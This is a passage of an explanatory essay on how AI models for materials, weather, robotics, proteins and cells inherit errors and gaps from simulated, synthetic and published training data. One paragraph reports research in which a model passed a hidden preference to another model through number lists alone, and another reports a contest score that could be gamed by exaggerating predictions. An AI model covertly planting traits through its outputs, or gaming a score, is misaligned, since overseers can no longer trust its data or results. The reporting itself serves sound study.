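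Chemists generally want errors in such energies to be below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. On a standard collection of 55 test sets, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the conventional functionals that Luise and colleagues tested. The most accurate conventional functionals also take several times more computation to evaluate. For most of a separate set of small molecules, Skala's average error in the energy needed to pull them apart is 0.92 kilocalories per mole. The researchers removed from the training data any molecule of more than two atoms that matched one in these tests, so the network hadn't simply memorised the answers.

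Three conventional functionals are more accurate than Skala on a common set of 76 reaction barriers, where Skala's average error of 1.75 kcal/mol is enough to make a predicted reaction speed wrong by a factor of about twenty. Its training data also contain little about transition metals such as iron, which matter for many catalysts and batteries. Training Skala for materials whose electrons interact especially strongly would require the computationally demanding methods that it lets users avoid, and reliable data for these materials are hard to produce even with those methods.

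Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on molecules and single atoms, so solids are a further test. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied it unchanged to crystals. Its average band gap error on 15 materials was 0.43 eV, similar to that of widely used conventional functionals that require more computation. But it consistently underestimated the distances between atoms in another set of crystals. Skala's training therefore carried over only partly to solids.

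This progress has a mathematical limit. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient way to compute the exact functional for every possible system would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are too hard even for quantum computers. If that belief is right, no functional can be both exact and efficient to compute for all systems. But this limit concerns the worst case, and the materials people want to make may be much easier. AlphaFold already predicts protein structures without the computation needed to simulate folding, so nobody can infer from the computing time of today's methods how accurate a faster method could become.

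Quantum computers are another approach to the same problem. Their memory elements, called qubits, can hold many combinations of values at once, and 300 of them can represent a state that would take an ordinary computer 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down. This suits them to simulating electrons, as the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in the early 1980s. They could make nearly exact calculations practical for some materials, though their errors have so far kept them from replacing ordinary computers in this work. Like learned functionals, they reduce the computation needed, but neither would reveal which impurities a sample contains or extend weather forecasts much further ahead.

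Neural operators are networks that learn to turn one pattern spread over space into another, such as today's winds and pressures into tomorrow's. They are often used to emulate slow simulations. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist who helped develop them, argues that science is held back by the difficulty of testing ideas rather than a lack of them. In her view, AI will contribute most to discovery by simulating physics well enough to make many of the tests unnecessary. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science, makes a similar case for materials. Kohli (2026) says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that the laws of quantum chemistry are well understood but take a great deal of computation to simulate directly, so his team trained a network to approximate them. He adds that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising materials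 it finds.

Speed also helps a little with the other two obstacles. A forecaster with a fast emulator can run thousands of forecasts from slightly different starting states and see how often a storm reaches the coast, although each forecast still becomes inaccurate just as early. She can also search for the starting states that best fit a few scattered measurements, but the fewer the measurements, the more starting states will fit them.

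## What do AI models inherit from simulated and synthetic training data?

An emulator trains on the output of a simulation, so it learns to match the simulation rather than the world. Suppose the true band gap of a material is r, the simulation gives s and the emulator gives e. Then

|e − r| ≤ |e − s| + |s − r|.

The emulator's error is therefore at most its error in copying the simulation plus the simulation's own error. Training on more simulation runs reduces the first error but not the second.

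In a hypothetical example, a simulation underestimates every band gap by 0.5 eV. An emulator trained on its results for 1,000 materials gives answers within 0.4 eV of the simulation's, and each tenfold increase in training data halves this margin.

| Simulated materials in training | Largest distance from the simulation (eV) | Error against reality (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
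| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Even when trained on a million simulated materials, the emulator is still wrong by about 0.5 eV. If its developers test it only on other simulated materials, they will never see an error above 0.05 eV.

A few real measurements can correct most of this. If a laboratory measures ten materials and finds that the emulator's predictions are 0.5 eV too low on average, it can add 0.5 eV to all of them. If the simulation's error varies by about 0.1 eV from one material to the next, the corrected predictions will typically be wrong by a little over 0.1 eV. But the correction depends on new materials resembling the ten. If the simulation is 1.5 eV too low for some other family of materials, the corrected predictions for that family will still be 1 eV too low. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific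 Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, expects measurements to become more valuable as simulations multiply, because they show where researchers can trust the simulated results.

An emulator can also be more accurate than the simulation it was trained on. Training on many examples partly averages out random errors, which are too high for one material and too low for the next, but not errors that are consistently too high or too low.

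### Crystals predicted from calculations

Google DeepMind's GNoME networks predict which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the 2023 paper on GNoME, takes these energies from density functional theory (DFT). The networks select promising candidates, DFT calculations test them, and the results become training data for the next round.

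Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 crystals that were stable according to DFT. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that they considered stable. The rest had lower energies than combinations of previously known compounds, but not lower than combinations that included the new crystals.

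According to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*, other researchers had independently made only 736 of the predicted crystals when the work came out. *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning*, a Google DeepMind talk by Aykol (2024), gave the same figure almost a year later. These 736 crystals confirm that some of the predictions are right, but a success rate can't be calculated from them because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

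In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's database of stable structures, and found a known compound with a matching structure for each. About 11 per cent of the database is compounds of highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which have few practical uses. Cheetham and Seshadri were still impressed that GNoME had found a new composition within one complicated family of metals.

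Their most important criticism concerns how the atoms are arranged. One predicted crystal, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium atoms in separate, regular positions. The two have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix at random. Which arrangement forms depends on the free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy, T is the absolute temperature, and S is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can arrange themselves in more ways. GNoME's calculations in effect set T to zero, so even a tiny difference in E favours the ordered crystal. Chemists usually make such compounds in a furnace. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements at random in equal numbers lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 (k is Boltzmann's constant), or about 0.08 eV per atom. For two elements this similar, that should easily outweigh any preference for order.

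Ten entries is a small sample, but Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of the whole database with that of known crystals. The four most common symmetry types among the predictions, which make up about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent. Forcing similar atoms into separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry in this way. Another critic had raised the same problem with the A-Lab, an automated laboratory.

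A network could reproduce these calculations perfectly and still predict crystals that nobody could make in the form described. GNoME's training data left out the entropy of mixing. Researchers already know how to estimate it, so they would not need an experiment to fill this particular gap.

Other errors come from DFT itself, and several groups are now training networks on calculations with a more accurate functional, r²SCAN. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) reports that a network that predicts the forces between atoms agrees better with experiments when trained on r²SCAN data. These calculations take about four times as long as with the older functional, PBE. Partly for this reason, the r²SCAN dataset is only about a twentieth the size of the PBE dataset and covers 70 elements instead of 96. *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (2026) extends the r²SCAN dataset to more elements, and *MP-ALOE*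 (2025) presents another dataset calculated with the same functional.

Researchers can compensate for having less of the better data by training a network first on the older calculations and then on the new ones. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) does this with about 190,000 r²SCAN structures. The method resembles correcting an emulator with a few measurements, but here the corrections are also calculations and have their own errors.

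A network can also inherit gaps from the choice of cases to simulate. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Bowen Deng and colleagues found that several networks trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions underestimated the forces on atoms far from those positions. The error was so regular that further training on even one additional calculation could largely correct it.

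### Weather forecasts

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The physical model forecasts the atmosphere a few hours ahead. Software adjusts this forecast to fit readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations, and the adjusted state becomes the starting point of the next forecast. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

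An AI model trained on ERA5 can forecast better than the physical model used to produce ERA5, because each state it learns to predict includes corrections from real observations. It can learn from these corrections how the atmosphere departs from the physical model. But it also learns any errors that the observations did not correct.

Tropical cyclone forecasts show both effects. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, an AI model called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the ensemble did. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds.

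Cyclones in ERA5 are also too weak, partly because its grid is too coarse for the narrow ring of strong winds around a cyclone's centre. The developers had trained FGN and this version of GenCast further on another ECMWF dataset with stronger storms, but the storms the models predicted were still close to ERA5's in intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim this proves ERA5 is the cause. Other research suggests that developers can reduce the problem. In *TCBench* (2026), a comparison of cyclone forecasts, models predicted intensity much better if their developers had trained them specifically for extreme events or corrected their output afterwards.

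A harder problem arises when the training data contain no example of what a model has to predict. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation. They used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an AI model that they had the resources to train repeatedly. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other networks after removing a random quarter of the data that contained no such cyclones.

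They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The control networks and those trained on all the data predicted fairly well how the storms would strengthen, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, while the storms' pressures in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast ordinary weather and the storms' paths about as well as the other networks, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem.

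The networks could apply some of what they learned in one ocean to another. Networks trained on everything except the strong cyclones of the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in that region, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Results for the North Atlantic were similar. But storms outside the tropics did not help, although the training data included many with equally low pressures. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Sun and colleagues conclude that the networks can learn from storms elsewhere if the same physical processes drive them.

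It is less clear whether AI models generally fail on unprecedented weather. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when the weather exceeded the old record by more. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect model of the same type could make these errors. The three models each give a single forecast, and models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 °C, the best such forecast is 41 °C, which is 3 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 44 °C and breaks the record.

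Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models that produce many possible forecasts, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather over land in 2022. The AI models forecast record heat and cold better at almost every range from two to ten days ahead. Their advantage on heat grew the further temperatures exceeded the record, partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extremes too often. Their advantage on record winds shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts.

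The data used to judge the forecasts can also affect how models rank. A test against ERA5 may favour a model trained on ERA5, and Van Velthoven and colleagues found that rankings of older models could reverse with a different reference dataset. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found AI models ahead on record heat, and confirmed this with weather station readings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the scoring method can change the ranking too. The physics-based model predicts records more often, which helps it in tests that count only the days when a record was set, because those tests ignore false alarms.

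These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. Its control networks also gave single forecasts and still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so averaging can't explain why the networks trained without strong cyclones failed. The training data also differed. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network trained on the whole world already has examples of it in its training data, whereas strong cyclones were missing from the data for every region.

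As a remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest simulating storms stronger than any on record and adding them to the training data. This is possible because the equations in a physical model also apply to such storms.

Other groups are trying to make the training data depend less on the physical model. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, trained a network to match both ERA5 and direct measurements from stations, balloons, ships and buoys. Its estimates of conditions near the ground were more accurate than ERA5's. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, built ObsCast, which uses no output from a physical model. One network learns to fill in the weather between stations, which produces complete maps of past weather. A second network learns to predict these maps from the raw observations of the hours before. For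 the United States, ObsCast generally beat the main physics-based models up to 18 hours ahead, although one of them predicted temperature slightly better after 14 hours. ObsCast also did well at stations left out of its training.

ObsCast covers only regions with many instruments. Its errors in the United States grew near the Canadian border, where it had little information about approaching weather. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes ECMWF's GraphDOP, which makes global forecasts directly from satellite and ground measurements. *OCELOT* (2026) follows a similar approach. According to Zhao and colleagues, global systems that learn only from observations still forecast considerably worse than the physical models.

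### Robots trained in simulation

A simulated robot can practise for the equivalent of years in a few days, and nothing breaks when it falls. Contact between objects is the hardest thing to simulate. A typical simulator treats objects as rigid and describes each surface with a few fixed numbers, but a real rubber fingertip changes shape, and friction varies with dust and moisture. Small errors can cause failure. A peg that is a fraction of a millimetre out of line may jam instead of sliding into its hole.

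Suppose a robot lifts a half-kilogram bottle by squeezing it between two fingers, each with force F. Friction holds the bottle if

2μF ≥ mg,

where μ measures how much the surfaces grip and mg is the bottle's weight, 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the robot can learn that squeezing with 4.9 newtons is enough. A wet bottle with a μ of 0.35 needs 7 newtons, so it will slip.

In *domain randomisation*, developers vary the simulator's settings during training. If they vary the friction coefficient μ between 0.3 and 0.8, the robot has to learn to squeeze with at least 8.2 newtons. This will hold the wet bottle but might crush a paper cup. A robot with touch sensors could squeeze harder only when it feels an object slip, but to learn this in simulation it needs realistic simulated touch. Randomisation also can't prepare a robot for something the simulator leaves out, such as slack in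 the cable that moves a finger.

In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Two years later, OpenAI used this technique, called domain randomisation, to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The real hand succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts on easier scrambles, but only 20 per cent on the hardest.

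Simulation works especially well for flying, where the robot touches only air. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, controlled by a network trained in simulation, beat three former world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. Walking learned in simulation also transfers fairly well to real robots, because they can correct a misplaced foot on the next step, but real measurements still help. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded a four-legged robot's motors for a few minutes and trained a network to imitate them. With that network in the simulator, the robot learned to run faster than it ever had.

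Tairan He and colleagues used a similar correction in *ASAP* (2025) to teach a humanoid robot athletic jumps and kicks. They trained it in simulation, recorded how its real movements differed from the simulated ones, and trained a second network to correct the simulator. The real tests overheated the motors and damaged two robots, which limited how much data the team could collect.

Handling objects is harder, and developers often combine simulated and real practice. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues found in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) that adding simulated examples to real ones improved robots' performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent. The simulated examples helped even when they differed noticeably from the real tasks, but the robots also learned from real examples.

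### Models trained on other models' output

A language model that trains on text from an earlier model can inherit that model's errors in the same way. Repeating the process can make them worse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces this proportion exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents for the next model to train on, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is

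0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The next model then never learns about the disease, and neither does any later model that trains only on its output.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term *model collapse* for the decline in models trained on earlier models' output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and continued for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in each generation's training data. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had found similar problems in 2023 with models trained on generated images. When they kept only the best-looking images in each generation, image quality was maintained but variety fell faster.

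Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In a simple mathematical model, where the first generation has an average squared error of E, the errors after n generations are

replacing: nE

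accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E.

After ten generations, the error is 10E with replacement but about 1.55E with accumulation, and with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64E. When data accumulate, each new generation contributes a smaller share of the dataset, so its errors matter less. Experiments with language models, images and molecules also showed that accumulation avoided collapse.

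Synthetic data may stop improving a model even if the model avoids collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that if even a small fixed share of the data comes from a flawed model, the error may stop falling as the dataset grows. The emulator in the opening example has the same problem, because more data only makes it match its flawed source more closely.

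*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that papers written with AI will narrow the range of ideas in future training data. The experiments on model collapse don't settle how serious this is, since people choose and edit much of what they publish, and older papers remain available.

Synthetic data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed a tendency to another through lists of numbers alone. In one experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote the lists, and a second model trained on them became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The transfer occurred mainly when both models had started as copies of the same model, so training on output from a model with a different starting point may reduce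 the risk.

Checking synthetic data before training on it can help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that selecting a model's better answers can prevent model collapse, even if the checker sometimes makes mistakes. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check a model's proofs. Checking a model's proposed crystals with density functional theory (DFT) will remove many bad ones, but will also keep those that look stable only because the calculation ignores entropy.

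## What do AI models inherit from measured and published data?

A model trained on measurements does not inherit a simulation's errors, but it can learn only from what people chose to measure and publish. Even in protein research, which has some of the best measured data in science, models become unreliable where data are lacking.

### What AlphaFold learned from

Researchers usually find the shape of a protein by growing a crystal of it and recording how the crystal scatters X-rays, or by freezing many copies and imaging them with an electron microscope. Kohli writes that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold 2 trained on structures that researchers had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Even at 100,000 dollars each, those structures would have cost more than 10 billion dollars.

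AlphaFold 2 also uses the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 80 of a chain touch in the folded protein, and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation makes both positive, they repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes the originally positive one negative restores the attraction. Biologists therefore find both opposite-charge pairs among living species, but rarely two charges of the same sign. Anyone who knows the charge at position 20 can usually predict the charge at position 80, and if the two opposite-charge pairs are equally common, the positions share about one bit of mutual information. Positions far apart in the folded protein usually share much less. From the correlations between many pairs of positions, a network can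 work out which parts of the chain lie close together.

AI models can infer which amino acids touch in a folded protein from the sequences of related proteins, without anyone having measured those contacts. Natural selection had already removed most of the proteins that didn't work, and sequencing the rest is cheap. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) attribute AlphaFold 2's success on difficult proteins that had no relative of known structure to these sequences. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack this evolutionary evidence.

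The evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy is unusually good because it comes from CASP, a regular contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Kohli recounts that the first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough for scientists to use, and that its successor reached atomic-level accuracy in 2020. AlphaFold 2 is the best case so far of a model replacing experiments, and it required about fifty years of earlier experiments.

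### How drugs bind to proteins

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 (2024), predict the shape of a protein with a small molecule, or ligand, attached. Proteins have not evolved alongside newly invented drugs, so their sequences contain no comparable record of how these drugs bind. The models have to learn binding mainly from measured structures, and researchers have rarely measured the same drug-like molecule in many different pockets.

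Škrinjar and colleagues built a test set, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they tested. They scored each structure from 0 to 100 for similarity to the closest training example, multiplying the share of the pocket in common by the overlap between the ligands, so an example with 80 per cent of the pocket in common and half the ligand overlapping gives a score of 40. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their measured positions (a little more than the length of a chemical bond) and its contacts with the protein were mostly right.

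All four models did worse as similarity to their training data fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes an almost linear decline to well below the 80 to 90 per cent success rates that developers usually report. Those rates make the models look better than they are because most new structures resemble old ones. In PoseBusters, a popular test set, 87 per cent of cases have a similarity score above 50.

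The unfamiliar cases don't seem physically harder. Škrinjar and colleagues tested a conventional docking program, which tries out positions for the ligand and estimates the forces. Given the true shape of each protein with its ligand bound, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. In practice, researchers would have that shape only from the measurement that the program is supposed to replace. For familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the closest training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

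More data of the same kind didn't help much. A later model, Boltz-2, trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank, which made more of the test cases familiar. But Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 on those that were still unfamiliar.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the pocket where the human protein CDK2 binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. When they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, all four models they tested left the ATP in place. When they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, two of the models still put the ATP entirely inside it. Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

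Only some of these predictions were clearly wrong. In simulations that Masters and colleagues ran as a check, ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original pocket and 42 per cent of the time in the glycine version, so leaving it in the glycine version was reasonable. It was never bound in the pocket full of phenylalanine. Of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly in a larger set of 285 complexes, more than half stayed in the same position after changes of this kind. Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: these models look up related proteins in a database, and the search probably returns the same relatives after the change, so much of the input stays the same.

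The models did respond to some chemical changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which gradually stops it from binding to its protein, and AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding pocket. Another model, Chai-1, placed the sugar outside the pocket after a single methyl group was added, although in the simulations it was still bound 81 per cent of the time at that stage.

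Models can also fail on cases that they have probably seen. Walters describes a study in which Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca tested co-folding models on 16 proteins, each with a main binding site and a second one elsewhere. Several models often put ligands for the second site into the main one. The correct structures had been public since before 2021 and were probably in the training data, but structures with a ligand in the main site far outnumbered them. The models seem to have learned crystallographers' tendency to study the main site along with the chemistry.

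### What newer binding models have changed

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, accepts that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on structures unlike its training examples. It reports that its newer system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate on the least familiar cases in the Runs N' Poses test set. Clinical Laboratory International puts the figures at 50 per cent for IsoDDE and 23.3 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Polaris' public version of the test set has only 76 cases in this group, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

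However, the company ran the comparison itself. IsoDDE is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that developers of open-source tools have to guess how to match it. They can't tell whether the gain came from a better method or from better data. If it came from the method alone, the older models made poor use of the measurements they had.

*Pearl* (2025), from the drug-discovery company Genesis, reports a success rate of 85.2 per cent for its model on Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3. These averages cover the whole test set, in which about three-quarters of the ligands have similarity scores above 50, so they don't show how well Pearl handles unfamiliar cases.

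Existing models can be quite useful for a protein that researchers already know well. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on newly measured ligands of one coronavirus protein. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. Structures of the same protein with other ligands were already public, as they often are once a drug project is under way. Walters reports that developers of co-folding models think most drug discovery involves well-studied proteins like this one, whereas many others in the field think most effort goes into new targets.

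Chemists also need to know which predictions to trust. *Pyrite* (2026), from the developers of a competing model, reports that the confidence scores of Boltz-2 and two other recent models barely beat chance at ranking the models' own predictions. Walters uses co-folding to suggest where a molecule might bind and relies on experiments to check.

### Virtual cells

Biologists also want to predict how a cell responds when they change the activity of one of its genes. Several groups have trained large networks, called single-cell foundation models, on records of which genes are active in millions of individual cells. If these models worked well enough, a laboratory could search for drug targets on a computer.

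Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks on data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted how the other pairs would affect the rest of the cell's genes.

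The researchers compared them with a formula that simply adds up the two separate effects:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither).

Here y is the logarithm of a gene's activity. If changing A alone doubles a third gene's activity and changing B alone quadruples it, the formula predicts that changing both will increase it eightfold. All seven models had larger errors than this formula, which uses no data on pairs.

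The formula can't predict interactions, where two changes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. These are what a biologist would most want to learn from a model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. None of the models detected interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell.

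In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in the training data. None of the deep networks was consistently more accurate than predicting the average response to all the other changes. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on experiments on the same genes in a different type of cell. Training on the large collections of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit. Those collections are mostly observational, so the result fits the causal hierarchy theorem. It doesn't prove that the theorem is the reason, since the networks may also have made poor use of their data.

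Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also beat the best deep networks with a simple baseline. Earlier claims for such networks rested on easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared one of the networks with an older network, a model of gene regulation and a baseline that predicted no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that the older network was never designed to predict the effects of unseen genetic changes.

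Researchers still disagree about how to score such predictions. Many gene changes stress a cell in similar ways, so a model can get a low average error by predicting the usual stress response for every gene. *Systema* finds that simple averages do about as well as established methods on ten datasets, and proposes scoring models on how well they predict the effects specific to each change. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as open.

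Scoring was also a problem in the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest run by the nonprofit Arc Institute in 2025. The institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in human stem cells, one at a time, and withheld the results for 100 of them as the final test. One of the contest's three scores measured whether a prediction was closer to the true result for its own gene than to the results for other genes. This would penalise a model that always predicted the average. But researchers later showed that the score also depends on the overall size of the predicted effects, so a model could improve its score by exaggerating them.

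Experimenters are now collecting much more data on interventions. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, records how about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines responded to more than a thousand drug treatments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' result with the second cell type suggests that data like these should help more than additional data on undisturbed cells.

### Knowledge missing from papers

Language models learn much of their science from published papers, which leave out a good deal of what scientists know. Bisht and colleagues, who argue that today's AI agents are not built for autonomous discovery, distinguish two kinds of missing knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what experienced researchers know but rarely write down, such as which published recipe needs an undocumented adjustment or which measurement looks too clean to be true. Failure knowledge covers attempts that did not work, which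 journals seldom publish.

Even a careful description of a method can omit a detail that affects the results. In 2014, cancer researchers in Berkeley and Boston reported spending about a year trying to find out why their laboratories got different results from the same kind of breast tissue. One laboratory had stirred its samples vigorously and the other had rocked them gently. Neither had thought this worth mentioning in its earlier papers, so an AI system could not have found the explanation there.

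When failed experiments go unpublished, gaps in the data are also hard to interpret. Suppose every published recipe for a crystal uses a temperature between 100 and 140 °C. Neither a reader nor a model trained on the recipes can determine from them whether higher temperatures failed or nobody tried them.

The best evidence that failures are useful comes from a 2016 study by Paul Raccuglia and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite. The chemists trained a model on nearly 4,000 attempts to make crystals, recorded in old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. When they tried to make new crystals from untested ingredients, the conditions the model recommended worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The study shows that such records are valuable, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the failures,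 because the notebooks also contained successes and the model was compared with people rather than with the same model trained only on successes.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that a model trained on the published consensus is unlikely to contradict it. Their example is from 1982, when Dan Shechtman passed electrons through an alloy and saw a pattern of spots with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. They think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the observation, but many human experts dismissed it too. In the same year, the crystallographer Alan Mackay published a theoretical pattern with closely related symmetry, and a system that read widely might have connected the two. Co-Scientist's correct hypothesis about phage tails, which did not assume a restriction that specialists had taken for granted, also suggests that a model can depart from what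 a field believes.

Bisht and colleagues ran their own experiment to measure how varied AI models' ideas are. They gave 12 leading models from four developers about a hundred recent papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that extended each one. They then estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained, counting a group of near-duplicates as little more than one idea.

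| Source of ten hypotheses | Distinct ideas, materials papers | Distinct ideas, biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking many models therefore adds little variety. Bisht and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to give answers that human raters prefer. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of training on similar text, or from the task itself, since everyone who extends the same paper starts from the same place. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside those of ten human scientists given the same papers.

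They also cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, in which the agents ignored evidence 68 per cent of the time and revised a belief after contrary evidence only 26 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness in a scientist. But nobody has shown that the lack of published failures causes it, and better training could reduce it without new laboratory data.

### More papers on fewer topics

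If AI works best where data are plentiful, researchers who use it may drift towards those areas. Hao and colleagues looked for such a shift in a 2026 study of 41.3 million papers. According to Bisht and colleagues, Hao's team found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. Hao's team also found that the range of topics scientists study shrank by 4.63 per cent with the adoption of AI, and that engagement between scientists fell by 22 per cent.

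The figures on output don't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity. Scientists who were already productive, or had more money and students, may have adopted AI sooner, much as the mildly ill patients in the hospital example were more likely to take the drug. The narrowing in topics is also small, and other researchers may keep working on the neglected ones.

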